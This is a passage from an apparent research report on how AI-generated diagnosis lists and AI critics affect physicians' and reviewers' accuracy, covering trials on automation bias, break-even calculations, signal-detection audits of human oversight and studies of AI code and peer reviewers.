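*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) directly measured the effect of incomplete lists. Twenty-two physicians at a Japanese university hospital diagnosed 16 cases from histories that an automated system had written after interviewing real patients. Half the physicians saw only the histories, and the other half also saw the system's ten most likely diagnoses. Everyone had two minutes per case and could give up to three diagnoses. The researchers counted an answer as correct if any of the three was right.

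The researchers chose 16 cases so that the list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one in eight and left it out in the other eight. Some omissions were glaring, such as pneumonia in a 73-year-old woman with a fever and a cough. Others were more understandable, such as a heart attack in a 68-year-old man with a cough, diarrhoea and poor appetite.

| Cases | Correct with list | Correct without list | Difference (percentage points) | p-value |
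|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the list | 74 of 88 (84.1%) | 64 of 88 (72.7%) | +11.4 | 0.10 |
| Right diagnosis not on the list | 27 of 88 (30.7%) | 34 of 88 (38.6%) | −8.0 | 0.34 |
| All cases | 101 of 176 (57.4%) | 99 of 176 (56.3%) | +1.1 | 0.91 |

The list seems to have helped when it was complete and hurt when it wasn't, with almost no effect overall. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance.

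The cases that the system missed were harder for people as well as for the AI. Physicians who never saw the list also did far worse on them, so the missing answers can't explain the whole difference between the 84.1% and the 30.7%.

The published counts contain a small error. The two figures for physicians without the list, 64 and 34, add up to 98, but the total is 99. The paper also reports that the two groups together gave 139 correct answers when the right diagnosis was on the list. Physicians with the list gave 74 of those, so the other group must have given 65, not 64, which makes its accuracy on those cases 73.9%.

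#### The break-even point

A buyer can use these results to estimate how often a list must include the right answer to help on average. Let $G$ be the gain in accuracy when the list includes it and $L$ the loss when it doesn't. If the list includes the right answer in a share $c$ of cases, the average effect is $cG - (1-c)L$. This is zero when

$$c^* = \frac{L}{G + L}.$$

With the published figures, the break-even point $c^*$ is 8.0 / (11.4 + 8.0), or about 41%. The corrected count reduces the gain from 11.4 to 10.2 points and raises the break-even point to about 44%. The trial's lists included the right diagnosis in 50% of cases, just above break-even, which is why the overall gain was only about one point.

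Most of the tools described so far would pass this test, but it is rough. The trial is too small to rule out that incomplete lists do no harm, in which case any list that sometimes includes the right answer would be worth having. It is also too small to rule out that complete lists don't help. And the formula counts every error equally. Few hospitals would want a list that helps a doctor recognise ten bladder infections but leads her to miss one dissection, even though it would raise her average accuracy.

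An average can also hide groups of patients for whom the list does harm. A tool might include the right answer for 80% of patients with a cough but only 30% of those with dizziness. If its overall rate were 60%, it would be well above break-even, although doctors might diagnose patients with dizziness better without it.

### Listed diagnoses crowd out the doctor's own

In a second analysis of the same trial, Harada and colleagues checked each diagnosis the physicians wrote against the AI's ten. With the list, 70.2% matched, compared with 55.1% without it. Physicians with the list wrote about as many diagnoses as those without it (a median of 2.9 per case, compared with 2.8), so the extra matches replaced ideas of their own.

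When the list left out the right answer, 56.1% of the diagnoses written by physicians who saw it matched one of its entries. So did 39.9% of the diagnoses written by physicians who never saw it, because the wrong entries were often plausible diseases that a doctor would think of anyway. Seeing the list therefore raised the share of matching diagnoses by about 16 percentage points.

This shift could account for the whole drop in accuracy. In these eight cases, only a diagnosis from outside the list could be right. Physicians without the list wrote 149 such diagnoses (1.7 per case), 34 of them right. Physicians with the list wrote 107 (1.2 per case), 27 of them right. Physicians with the list therefore wrote fewer diagnoses of their own, but those diagnoses were right about as often (25%, compared with 23% without the list).

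The list affected the physicians' third choices most, raising the share of matches by almost 19 points, compared with 10 points for their first choices. The physicians apparently kept their own leading diagnosis more often and took their alternatives from the list. Without the list, a doctor might have used those alternatives to write down something unusual that the AI had missed.

Inexperienced doctors relied on the list most. Among interns, 79.3% of diagnoses matched when they had the list and 52.5% when they did not. Among attending physicians, who had finished their training, the figures were 63.7% and 56.4%, which is not a significant difference. Most of the interns said they had looked at the list straight after reading the case, while most of the other doctors said they had thought of their own diagnoses first. The interns' habit is consistent with searching the list instead of the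 case. However, there were only five interns, and they also knew less medicine, so the order in which they worked may not explain why they relied on the list more.

The trial also counted commission errors, defined here as answers in which every diagnosis was wrong and came from the list. These made up 25.0% of interns' answers, 12.5% of residents' and 9.4% of attending physicians'. The list didn't cause all of them, since physicians who never saw it must sometimes have written the same wrong diagnoses.

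The answer sheet probably made the crowding worse because it had only three spaces. A physician who copied an entry into the last one had no room for another idea. A doctor on a ward can write down a fourth diagnosis, though she may not keep more than about three in mind.

### The same cases with complete and incomplete lists

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (2021), Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues removed both the limit of three and the difference in difficulty. Ninety fourth-year medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. They could order any of 30 tests and examinations for each patient. Some students received an alphabetical checklist of 17 diagnoses. One version left out the right diagnoses for three of the patients, and another left them out for the other three, so for each patient, some students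 had a list that included the right diagnosis and others had a list that didn't.

The students who received a checklist also had to write down every diagnosis they considered. A comparison group had to do this without a checklist, and a control group gave only a final answer.

| Help given | Right diagnosis among those the student wrote down | Final answer correct | Average confidence (out of 100) | Time per case |
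|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt to write down diagnoses | 69% | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Prompt and complete checklist | 89% | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| Prompt and incomplete checklist | 66% | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

A complete checklist raised accuracy by 26 percentage points over the control group, which was clearly more than chance. An incomplete one lowered it by 6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.60). If both figures are accurate, a checklist needs to include the right diagnosis in about 19% of cases to break even. Compared with the group that had only the prompt, the break-even point is about 31%. Both are lower than in Harada's trial, mainly because complete checklists helped these medical students more, as they had more to learn from them.

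Kämmer's experiment also suggests that an incomplete checklist might do harm by making it harder for students to choose the right diagnosis from their own lists. Students with an incomplete checklist wrote down the right diagnosis in 66% of cases, almost the same as the 69% with only a prompt, so there is little sign that the checklist crowded out their own ideas when they had room to write them down. Assuming that everyone whose final answer was right had also written it down earlier, students who had listed the right diagnosis chose it about 77% of the time with only the prompt, 84% with a complete checklist and 65% with an incomplete one.

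One possible reason is that people treat a diagnosis's absence from an official-looking list as evidence against it. A doctor who thinks of a dissection herself may drop the idea when she sees that it isn't on the list. Kämmer and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the gap between 77% and 65% could be due to chance.

The effect on confidence is more certain. Students with an incomplete checklist were significantly more confident than the control group but no more accurate. The researchers had told them that the checklist might not include the right diagnosis. These students also spent the longest on these cases, perhaps because they sensed that something was wrong and kept looking without finding it, but they didn't order more tests than the other groups.

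### Incomplete lists in a real clinic

The hospital that supplied Harada's cases was already using such lists with patients. Its system asks each patient about 20 questions on a tablet in the waiting room, then gives the doctor a summary and ten possible diagnoses. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* (Kawamura, Harada and colleagues, 2022) covers 146 patients who had used the system and then needed unplanned admission within two weeks. Reviewers judged from the records whether the doctor had made a diagnostic error at the first visit.

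Doctors made errors in 16 of the 146 cases. The final diagnosis was known for 138 patients, and the AI's list had included it for 69 of them. Doctors made errors in 5 of those 69 cases (7.2%) and in 11 of the 69 where the list had left the diagnosis out (15.9%). The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Even if it is real, the missing diagnosis may not be the cause, because a patient whose account misleads the AI may also mislead the doctor. Harada's trial found that cases differed in difficulty in this way.

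The 11 errors suggest that doctors seldom went wrong by picking something else from the list. The doctor's wrong diagnosis matched an entry in only three cases. (The paper's text includes a fourth, but its table shows that this patient's true diagnosis was at the top of the list.) One of the three was a 77-year-old woman with palpitations. Her doctor diagnosed heart failure, which was tenth on the list. She actually had a blood clot in the lung, which wasn't listed. In the other eight cases, the doctor either reached no diagnosis or settled on one that the AI hadn't suggested, such as a cold.

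An incomplete list could still have contributed to some of those eight errors. A doctor decides what to examine partly based on her hypotheses, so if nothing on the list concerns the gallbladder, she may not press on the abdomen. The reviewers found problems with the physical examination in 9 of the 16 errors and with ordering tests in 13. But these problems are common wherever doctors miss diagnoses, and the study had no patients whose doctors worked without the system.

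All 16 patients had common diseases, and 15 had typical symptoms. So a hospital can't assume that a list will leave out only rare conditions that a doctor would probably have missed anyway.

### When the advice is wrong

Besides leaving out the right answer, a language model can argue persuasively for a wrong one. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations,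 according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice in half their cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Because half of the second group's advice was sound, the loss on the flawed cases alone may have been about twice the average.

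After 20 hours of training, doctors in the trial could still be misled by a list that left out the right answer. They all had the same training, so the results can't show whether it helps.

#### Whether the AI is to blame

In reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. Plenty of evidence supports them. In experiments without AI, a distracting detail in the case notes misled Al Essa's students, and an earlier patient misled Mamede's residents. The scores of Qazi's physicians might have fallen just as far if a senior colleague had given them the same bad advice.

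The trial can't resolve this objection. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), its public registration, describes a plan to treat a larger difference in scores between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias. But both groups had advice from ChatGPT, so the difference depends on both whether the advice was right and how physicians responded to a machine.

Two more groups would help answer two different questions. One would work without any advice. The current difference between the groups combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. If physicians working alone would have scored 74%, the flawed advice did almost no harm on balance, and the group that received it only missed out on help. If those working alone would have scored 84%, almost all of the difference is harm from the flawed advice.

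The other group would receive the same wrong advice, word for word, but attributed to a colleague or a reference book. If that group's scores fell as far as those of physicians who thought the advice came from an AI, Zwaan and her co-authors would be right, and "automation bias" would be a misleading name for the problem. If the scores fell less, that would mean physicians trust the same advice more when they think it came from an AI.

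The Madrid trial by Cusacovich and colleagues comes close to including the first of these groups, because each doctor also handled some consultations alone while the assistant ran without showing its suggestions. Doctors' first diagnoses matched a correct leading suggestion in 52.1% of all consultations when they could see it and 39.2% when they could not. They matched a wrong one in 20.7% of consultations with the assistant and 15.8% without it. Showing the suggestions therefore increased agreement with correct ones more than with wrong ones, but the trial was too small to establish how much harm the wrong ones did. No doctor in the trial received the same suggestions from a human.

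A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool mainly needs to know how doctors perform with its advice compared with no advice. The source of the advice matters more when the hospital decides how to protect its staff from being misled. Telling doctors how often the AI is wrong might be enough if the problem is that they trust machines too much. But if any confident suggestion misleads them, whoever or whatever it comes from, they need some way to check it against the patient's findings.

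#### Noticing the AI's influence

Doctors could protect themselves if they knew when an AI was misleading them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses for a case, use a chatbot and then rank them again. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups gave the AI higher influence ratings than the 94 students whose accuracy stayed the same.

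Hayden and colleagues conclude that the students did not appear to distinguish reliably between helpful and harmful influence. The ratings don't quite support that conclusion. The students rated how much the AI had influenced them, and those who changed their rankings reported more influence. But a student could know that the chatbot had changed her mind and still suspect that the change was for the worse. The researchers would have had to ask her whether she thought her second ranking was better.

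Students who did worst at first gained the most. The chatbot may not have caused all of that gain, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time, and the paper's summary describes no group that tried again without the chatbot.

### Safeguards for incomplete lists

The simplest safeguard is to end every list with "none of these", but research on fault trees and unnamed possibilities suggests that this may not be enough. People give too little weight to possibilities that nobody has spelled out, including those covered by "none of these". The warning that Kämmer's students received was a similar reminder, and they still became more confident when the checklist was incomplete. Every student with a checklist got the warning, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have done worse without it.

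A stronger version would ask the doctor to name at least one diagnosis that isn't on the list. This would directly counter the crowding in Harada's trial, where physicians with the list wrote down fewer ideas of their own. The answer should have its own space, so that an idea from the list can't take its place. Asking before the list appears would be better still for a doctor who tends to search the list first. Forced suggestions will probably be worse than unprompted ones, and doctors asked for one with every sore throat will start typing anything. It makes sense to ask only when the diagnosis is uncertain or an error would be dangerous.

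#### Findings that the list doesn't explain

A doctor is more likely to doubt a list if she can see what it fails to explain. Software can check the patient's findings against every entry and show the findings that none of them explains. If the list for chest pain contains a heart attack and a lung clot, the software might show that neither explains the difference in blood pressure between the patient's arms. The doctor then returns to the patient with a specific question that leads her to consider a problem with the aorta.

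INTERNIST-1 rated how important it was to explain each finding. A modern tool could do the same to avoid raising an alarm over an old scar or a mild headache.

Harada and colleagues suggest a related display that shows which symptoms led the AI to each diagnosis. A doctor who saw that a diagnosis was based only on vague symptoms, such as tiredness, might disregard it. Some of the doctors in their study had already suspected that certain lists were wrong, but only by intuition.

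Neither display would reveal every gap. Bronchitis explains a fever and a cough, so a list that included bronchitis but not pneumonia would leave neither finding unexplained. If nobody has measured the blood pressure in both arms, the software can't report a difference between them. A language model may also say that a diagnosis explains a finding when it doesn't, particularly if the same model wrote the list. Harada's and Kämmer's trials tested neither display, so a buyer should treat both as promising ideas that still need a trial.

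#### The list's miss rate

A tool can also show the doctor how often its lists leave out the right answer. Prediction sets come with this rate, at least on average and for patients like those in the calibration data. For other tools, the hospital has to measure it on past cases, using diagnoses that later tests confirmed. It should measure the rate separately for each common complaint.

The miss rate becomes more important as the doctor rules things out. Let $m$ be the chance that the right diagnosis is missing from the list, and $r$ the total probability of the listed diagnoses that she hasn't yet ruled out. The chance that the right diagnosis is missing is then

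$$P(\text{missing}) = \frac{m}{m + r}.$$

Suppose a list leaves out the right answer 10% of the time, so $r$ is 90% before any tests. The doctor then excludes a heart attack and a lung clot, which together accounted for 80 of the 90 percentage points. Now $r$ is 10%, and the chance that the right answer is missing has risen to 50%. Yet the list looks more settled because only a few entries remain. Software could update the chance that the answer is missing as results come in, and suggest a new list once it gets high. The calculation assumes that the tests are reliable and that the miss rate applies to this patient, so the result is only a guide.

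#### A tested warning

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a similar warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from the judgments of three other language models. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

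This is the most direct evidence that a safeguard can work, but it doesn't show which part of the warning helped. The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so it could make physicians more careful in general but couldn't help them identify which recommendations to distrust. The traffic light could help them do this, so it probably contributed more.

The traffic light was also tested under easier conditions than it would meet in a hospital. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, and three models that hadn't made those errors had a good chance of spotting them. When a model misses a diagnosis on its own, other models may miss it too because they learned from much the same text. The light would then be green, and the doctor would have one more reason to stop looking. Before relying on the light, a hospital should test it on past cases in which the model missed the diagnosis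 on its own, and count how many get a green light.

If a list too often leaves out the right diagnosis for one kind of patient, a designer can hide it for those patients. The break-even formula gives a starting point for setting the cutoff, using the gains and losses of the hospital's own doctors rather than those from Japan or Berlin. Interns and attending physicians may need different cutoffs. A list that falls below the cutoff may still be worth showing after the doctor has written down her own diagnoses, when it can no longer stop her from thinking of them.

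## Testing whether human review still catches errors

A warning light or a better display helps only if the person reviewing the AI's output then catches its mistakes. An auditor can measure whether the reviewer does, but not with the figures most organisations already collect.

### What a reviewer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, consider human oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. For that, the reviewer has to detect errors, have the power to act on them, and use that power. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat reliable detection as the crucial part because reviewers can't correct errors they haven't noticed.

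According to Gaube and colleagues, a doctor's review can fail to catch an AI's error at several points. Suppose an AI reports a heart attack in a patient who has an aortic dissection. If nobody has measured the blood pressure in both arms, the doctor has no evidence that would reveal the error. If somebody has, she may never open the screen that shows the two readings, or she may see that they differ and blame a faulty cuff.

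A reviewer who detects an error may still be unable or unwilling to act. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes physicians who want to prescribe outside the recommendations of a system called NarxCare. They can, but they risk a reputation as "overprescribers" and even the loss of their licence. In a Canadian survey, many judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour reliably, but preferred to use them because doing so made their decisions less risky for themselves. Training these people to spot errors would not address the problem, because they may already spot them. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

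### Why accuracy and agreement rates fall short

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. One reviewer approves every answer. Another overrules 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 45 of the 900 correct ones. The final answers are 90.0% accurate with the first reviewer and 91.5% accurate with the second, a small difference given that the first caught no errors and the second caught most of them.

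Agreement rates also don't show whether a reviewer catches errors. The second reviewer agreed with the AI 89.5% of the time, but someone who overruled 105 answers at random would have the same agreement rate and catch only about ten errors.

Few studies measure appropriate reliance on AI advice. Raees and Papangelis found 22 that did, after excluding studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind. In 20 of the 22, participants followed a sequence of steps, typically answering once before seeing the advice and again afterward. Only two of the 22 tested people with relevant expertise.

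### Separating discrimination from the evidence threshold

A reviewer's mistakes can change because she has become better or worse at telling cases apart, or because she wants more or less evidence before saying yes. *Signal detection theory* separates these two causes.

Suppose a doctor decides whether each patient has a dissection. Her *hit rate*, $H$, is the share of patients with a dissection for whom she says yes. Her *false alarm rate*, $F$, is the share of patients without one for whom she says yes. The theory assumes that the evidence she sees is stronger on average in patients with a dissection, but varies enough that the two groups overlap. She says yes whenever the evidence exceeds her *evidence threshold*.

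If the evidence in each group follows a normal curve of the same width, the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, shows how well she can tell the groups apart. This distance is her *sensitivity*, $d'$. (Doctors often use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone.) The *criterion*, $c$, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It follows that

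$$Z(H) = \tfrac{d'}{2} - c \quad\text{and}\quad Z(F) = -\tfrac{d'}{2} - c,$$

where $Z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, $Z(50\%)$ is 0, $Z(80\%)$ is 0.84 and $Z(20\%)$ is −0.84. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the sensitivity, and adding them gives the criterion:

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)].$$

Suppose the doctor's results change as follows when she starts using an AI.

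| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| With the AI | 90% | 35% | 1.67 | −0.45 |

With the AI, the doctor distinguishes patients with an aortic dissection from those without one as well as before, but she flags a dissection on less evidence. In a test of 100 cases, 60 of them dissections, she would be right 80 times with or without the AI. Using it would reduce her missed dissections from 12 to 6 and increase her false alarms from 8 to 14. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a dissection than to order a needless scan.

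The "signal" can also be an error by the AI, as in Langer, Baum and Schlicker's use of the theory. A hit then means that the reviewer flags a wrong output, so a reviewer with a low threshold is suspicious of the AI, whereas the doctor with a low threshold in the dissection example readily accepted its diagnosis. Anyone comparing criterion values from two studies should first check what "yes" meant in each.

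### Five designs compared

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures to compare recommendations with the hypothesis-driven support that Miller proposed in 2023. They analysed results from 290 people in the UK, recruited online. In each puzzle, participants saw 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and judged whether a particular theme was present. They did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. GPT-4 provided the AI's help, which the researchers set up to be right 70% of the time.

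A control group had no AI. The table shows how far the evidence threshold in each other group differed from theirs.

| What the AI provided | Difference in criterion (c) |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| A recommendation and a way to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, with no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

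The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or sensitivity. But participants who saw a recommendation accepted themes on less evidence, even when they could also explore alternatives. Adding an "explore alternatives" panel to a product that already recommends an answer may therefore not cancel the recommendation's influence.

The experiment doesn't establish that hypothesis-driven support leaves the threshold unchanged. With a standard error of 0.06, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.21 to 0.03, a range that includes the estimate for a plain recommendation.

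A lower threshold isn't always worse. The control group was strict, so the recommendations moved people towards a more balanced standard. Benk and Miller have forensic analysts in mind, who may accuse an innocent person by saying yes. But a doctor deciding whether to scan for a dissection might do well to say yes more readily.

People who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their thresholds significantly between the first ten puzzles and the last ten. The control group and the hypothesis-driven group did not. If the drift continues over months of use, a test on the day of purchase would underestimate it.

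Hypothesis-driven support also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation. That adds about 20 minutes over 60 decisions. Overall accuracy was no better, so the extra time is hard to justify unless the change in the kind of error matters a great deal.

Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but they tested only lay people and defined "expertise" as knowledge of the puzzle task. Participants who knew more told themes apart better, but their thresholds were no different from those of participants who knew less. This doesn't directly test whether knowledge protects people from a recommendation, which would require comparing how much a recommendation shifted each group. Radiologists or forensic analysts might respond differently.

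### An audit procedure

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, consider two ways to check this. A checklist might cover whether the reviewer has heard about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. It is easy to complete, but a reviewer could satisfy every item without catching any errors. An experiment can show whether reviewers catch errors, but it takes time and research skill, and its results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest using experiments where a checklist leaves the answer unclear.

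Testing whether reviewers still catch errors requires cases with confirmed answers. The auditor leaves the AI's output unchanged in most cases and plants errors in the rest, as Qazi did with ChatGPT's advice. Past cases in which the AI made its own mistakes are also valuable, because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The cases should be old or simulated so that no planted error can affect a patient.

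The reviewer gives her own answer, which the software locks. She then sees the AI's output and gives a final answer. The combinations below show how she used the AI's output.

| Her first answer | The AI's answer | Her final answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Useful change |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Correct advice not taken up (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful change (a commission error) |
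| Right | Wrong | Right | AI error resisted |

Tests of human review should count useful and harmful changes separately. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates of tumour cells with an AI's help. The experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's 67 times, which improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. An auditor who looked only at the net effect would see nine more estimates worsened than improved, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and would not know that the AI had changed 67 answers.

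Each count also has to be divided by the number of chances to make that change. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. The study's rates of "misdirection" (17%) and "constructive adoption" (16%) make harm and benefit look equal because they use different denominators. The 17% is a share of the ratings that experts revised after a planted error, whereas the 16% is a share of all ratings where the AI was right. Experts revised only 21% of the 312 ratings with planted errors, so the AI misdirected them in about 11, or less than 4%.

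The same experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. With an AI error as the signal, that gives a $d'$ of about 1.1 and a $c$ of about 0.7. They could distinguish good output from bad to some extent, but needed strong evidence before calling something an error. Better information might raise $d'$, and a clearer instruction about how serious a missed error is might lower $c$.

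The audit also needs an unaided group, which Qazi's trial lacked. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them shut it down, but so did a quarter of the pilots with a traditional checklist.

Reviewers working without AI should also get as much time for a second look as those working with it. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a pilot trial that does this. Fifty students will review scientific work and lock their first reviews. Some will then receive AI feedback, while the others continue unaided for the same length of time. The researchers will count the major problems students find, the false problems they add, and the sound judgments they abandon.

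For a diagnosis generator, the auditor should often plant the error by removing the right diagnosis from the list. The auditor can then compare how much doctors' answers overlap with the list when they see it and when they don't, as Harada did.

The test should use the software and time limits of the real job, and it should record what the reviewer does as well as what she thinks. If she marks an output as wrong but lets it through, the problem lies in her authority or incentives. The test also needs many planted errors. A reviewer who catches 9 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 26% to 66%, so pooling results across reviewers usually makes sense.

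### When an AI lists the possible flaws

An AI can also help a reviewer by reading a computer program or a scientific paper and listing possible flaws, and the reviewer then decides which are real. Like a list of diagnoses, this list can remind her of something she would have missed, or it can limit her attention to the flaws it contains.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested an early system of this kind at OpenAI. They trained CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described them, so the researchers knew which bugs were there. These bugs were harder for people to spot than ChatGPT's own, and more severe on average. CriticGPT caught many more of them than contractors who reviewed the code without help, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example.

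Contractors who started from CriticGPT's list wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. The contractors therefore mainly removed bad items and seldom added new ones. McAleese and colleagues also found that longer lists caught more real bugs but included more invented ones, a trade-off that also applies to lists of diagnoses.

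They then ran CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favor because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have been too willing to believe a written criticism.

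#### Real and invented flaws in 2025 and 2026

AI critics have since improved. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 code changes from public projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier.

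The original human reviewers missed some of these bugs, which were found only after the code was in use. The best AI reviewer found 64.2% of those, so it could add a good deal to human review. But performance fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. The benchmark also measures only whether the AI reviewer's comments include the known bug, not how many of its other comments are false.

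In a study of scientific peer review, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers. On a measure that combined correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine, so the AIs may have scored higher because they left out weaker points.

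About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human had raised, which is what a tool for widening hypotheses should do. But the AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans and exaggerated minor problems. The overlap between pairs of AI reviewers was 21%, compared with 3% between pairs of humans, so a second AI critic is likely to add less than a second person would.

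AI peer reviewers differ widely in how often they invent flaws. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for these systems, Reviewer2 found 64% of critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviews. Reviewer2 invented about 3.6% of the flaws it listed, while another system, CycleReviewer, invented about 16.2%. Both invention rates are minimums because the checking method tended to accept vague criticisms.

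*More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) argues that as AI critics produce more objections, the reviewer's main job becomes deciding which ones hold up. Its example is a review claiming that test data leaked into training, when the paper under review documents a clean split. The reviewer can reject that claim only by going back to the paper.

#### How the list directs attention

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 experienced developers each review three programs with planted problems, including one without help and one starting from a review by GPT-4. Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points and mostly looked at the code it mentioned. Starting from its review increased the number of minor problems they reported, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time.

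Many of the points may have been valid, so keeping 89% of them does not alone show deference. The narrower search is more worrying. In a third condition, the researchers gave developers a review that listed every planted problem and told them it was automatic. Developers again concentrated on the places it mentioned. That does little harm when a list is complete, but they could not know whether it was. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes the same risk for scientific reviews, where a detailed AI critique covers more of the evidence but also influences which issues people attend to.

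*Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) suggests that AI assistance harms human review more when the AI misses a defect than when it reports a false one. When the AI missed a real defect in a video game, testers who used it were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 34.8% for testers working alone. When the AI reported a defect that wasn't there, the figures were nearly equal (26.3% and 27.3%). Testers evidently checked what the AI pointed out but searched less carefully elsewhere. Those who also received detailed background knowledge did as well as unaided testers on missed defects (35.7%) but somewhat worse on false ones (21.8%).

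OpenAI's later code reviewer deliberately makes fewer comments. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They want a comment to appear only if its expected value is positive:

$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,A > 0.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the comment is correct, $S$ the harm it prevents if it is, $V$ the effort of checking it, and $A$ the extra harm from a false alarm. If a real bug would waste an hour, checking takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten, a comment is worth showing when it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. The cutoff would be far lower for a bug that could shut down a hospital's records.

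Developers change their code after 52.7% of this automated reviewer's comments. But a tool that withholds doubtful comments will miss more bugs, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. Tufano's results and the game-testing results suggest that human reviewers should search for flaws themselves before they see the tool's list, or at least search the parts that the list doesn't mention.

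Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what they see beside each item. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. On 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure, people who saw its reasoning and verdict did better when it was right and significantly worse when it was wrong. Seeing only the search results and quotations it had found raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where its verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help).

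### Whether deference to a better judge is a fault

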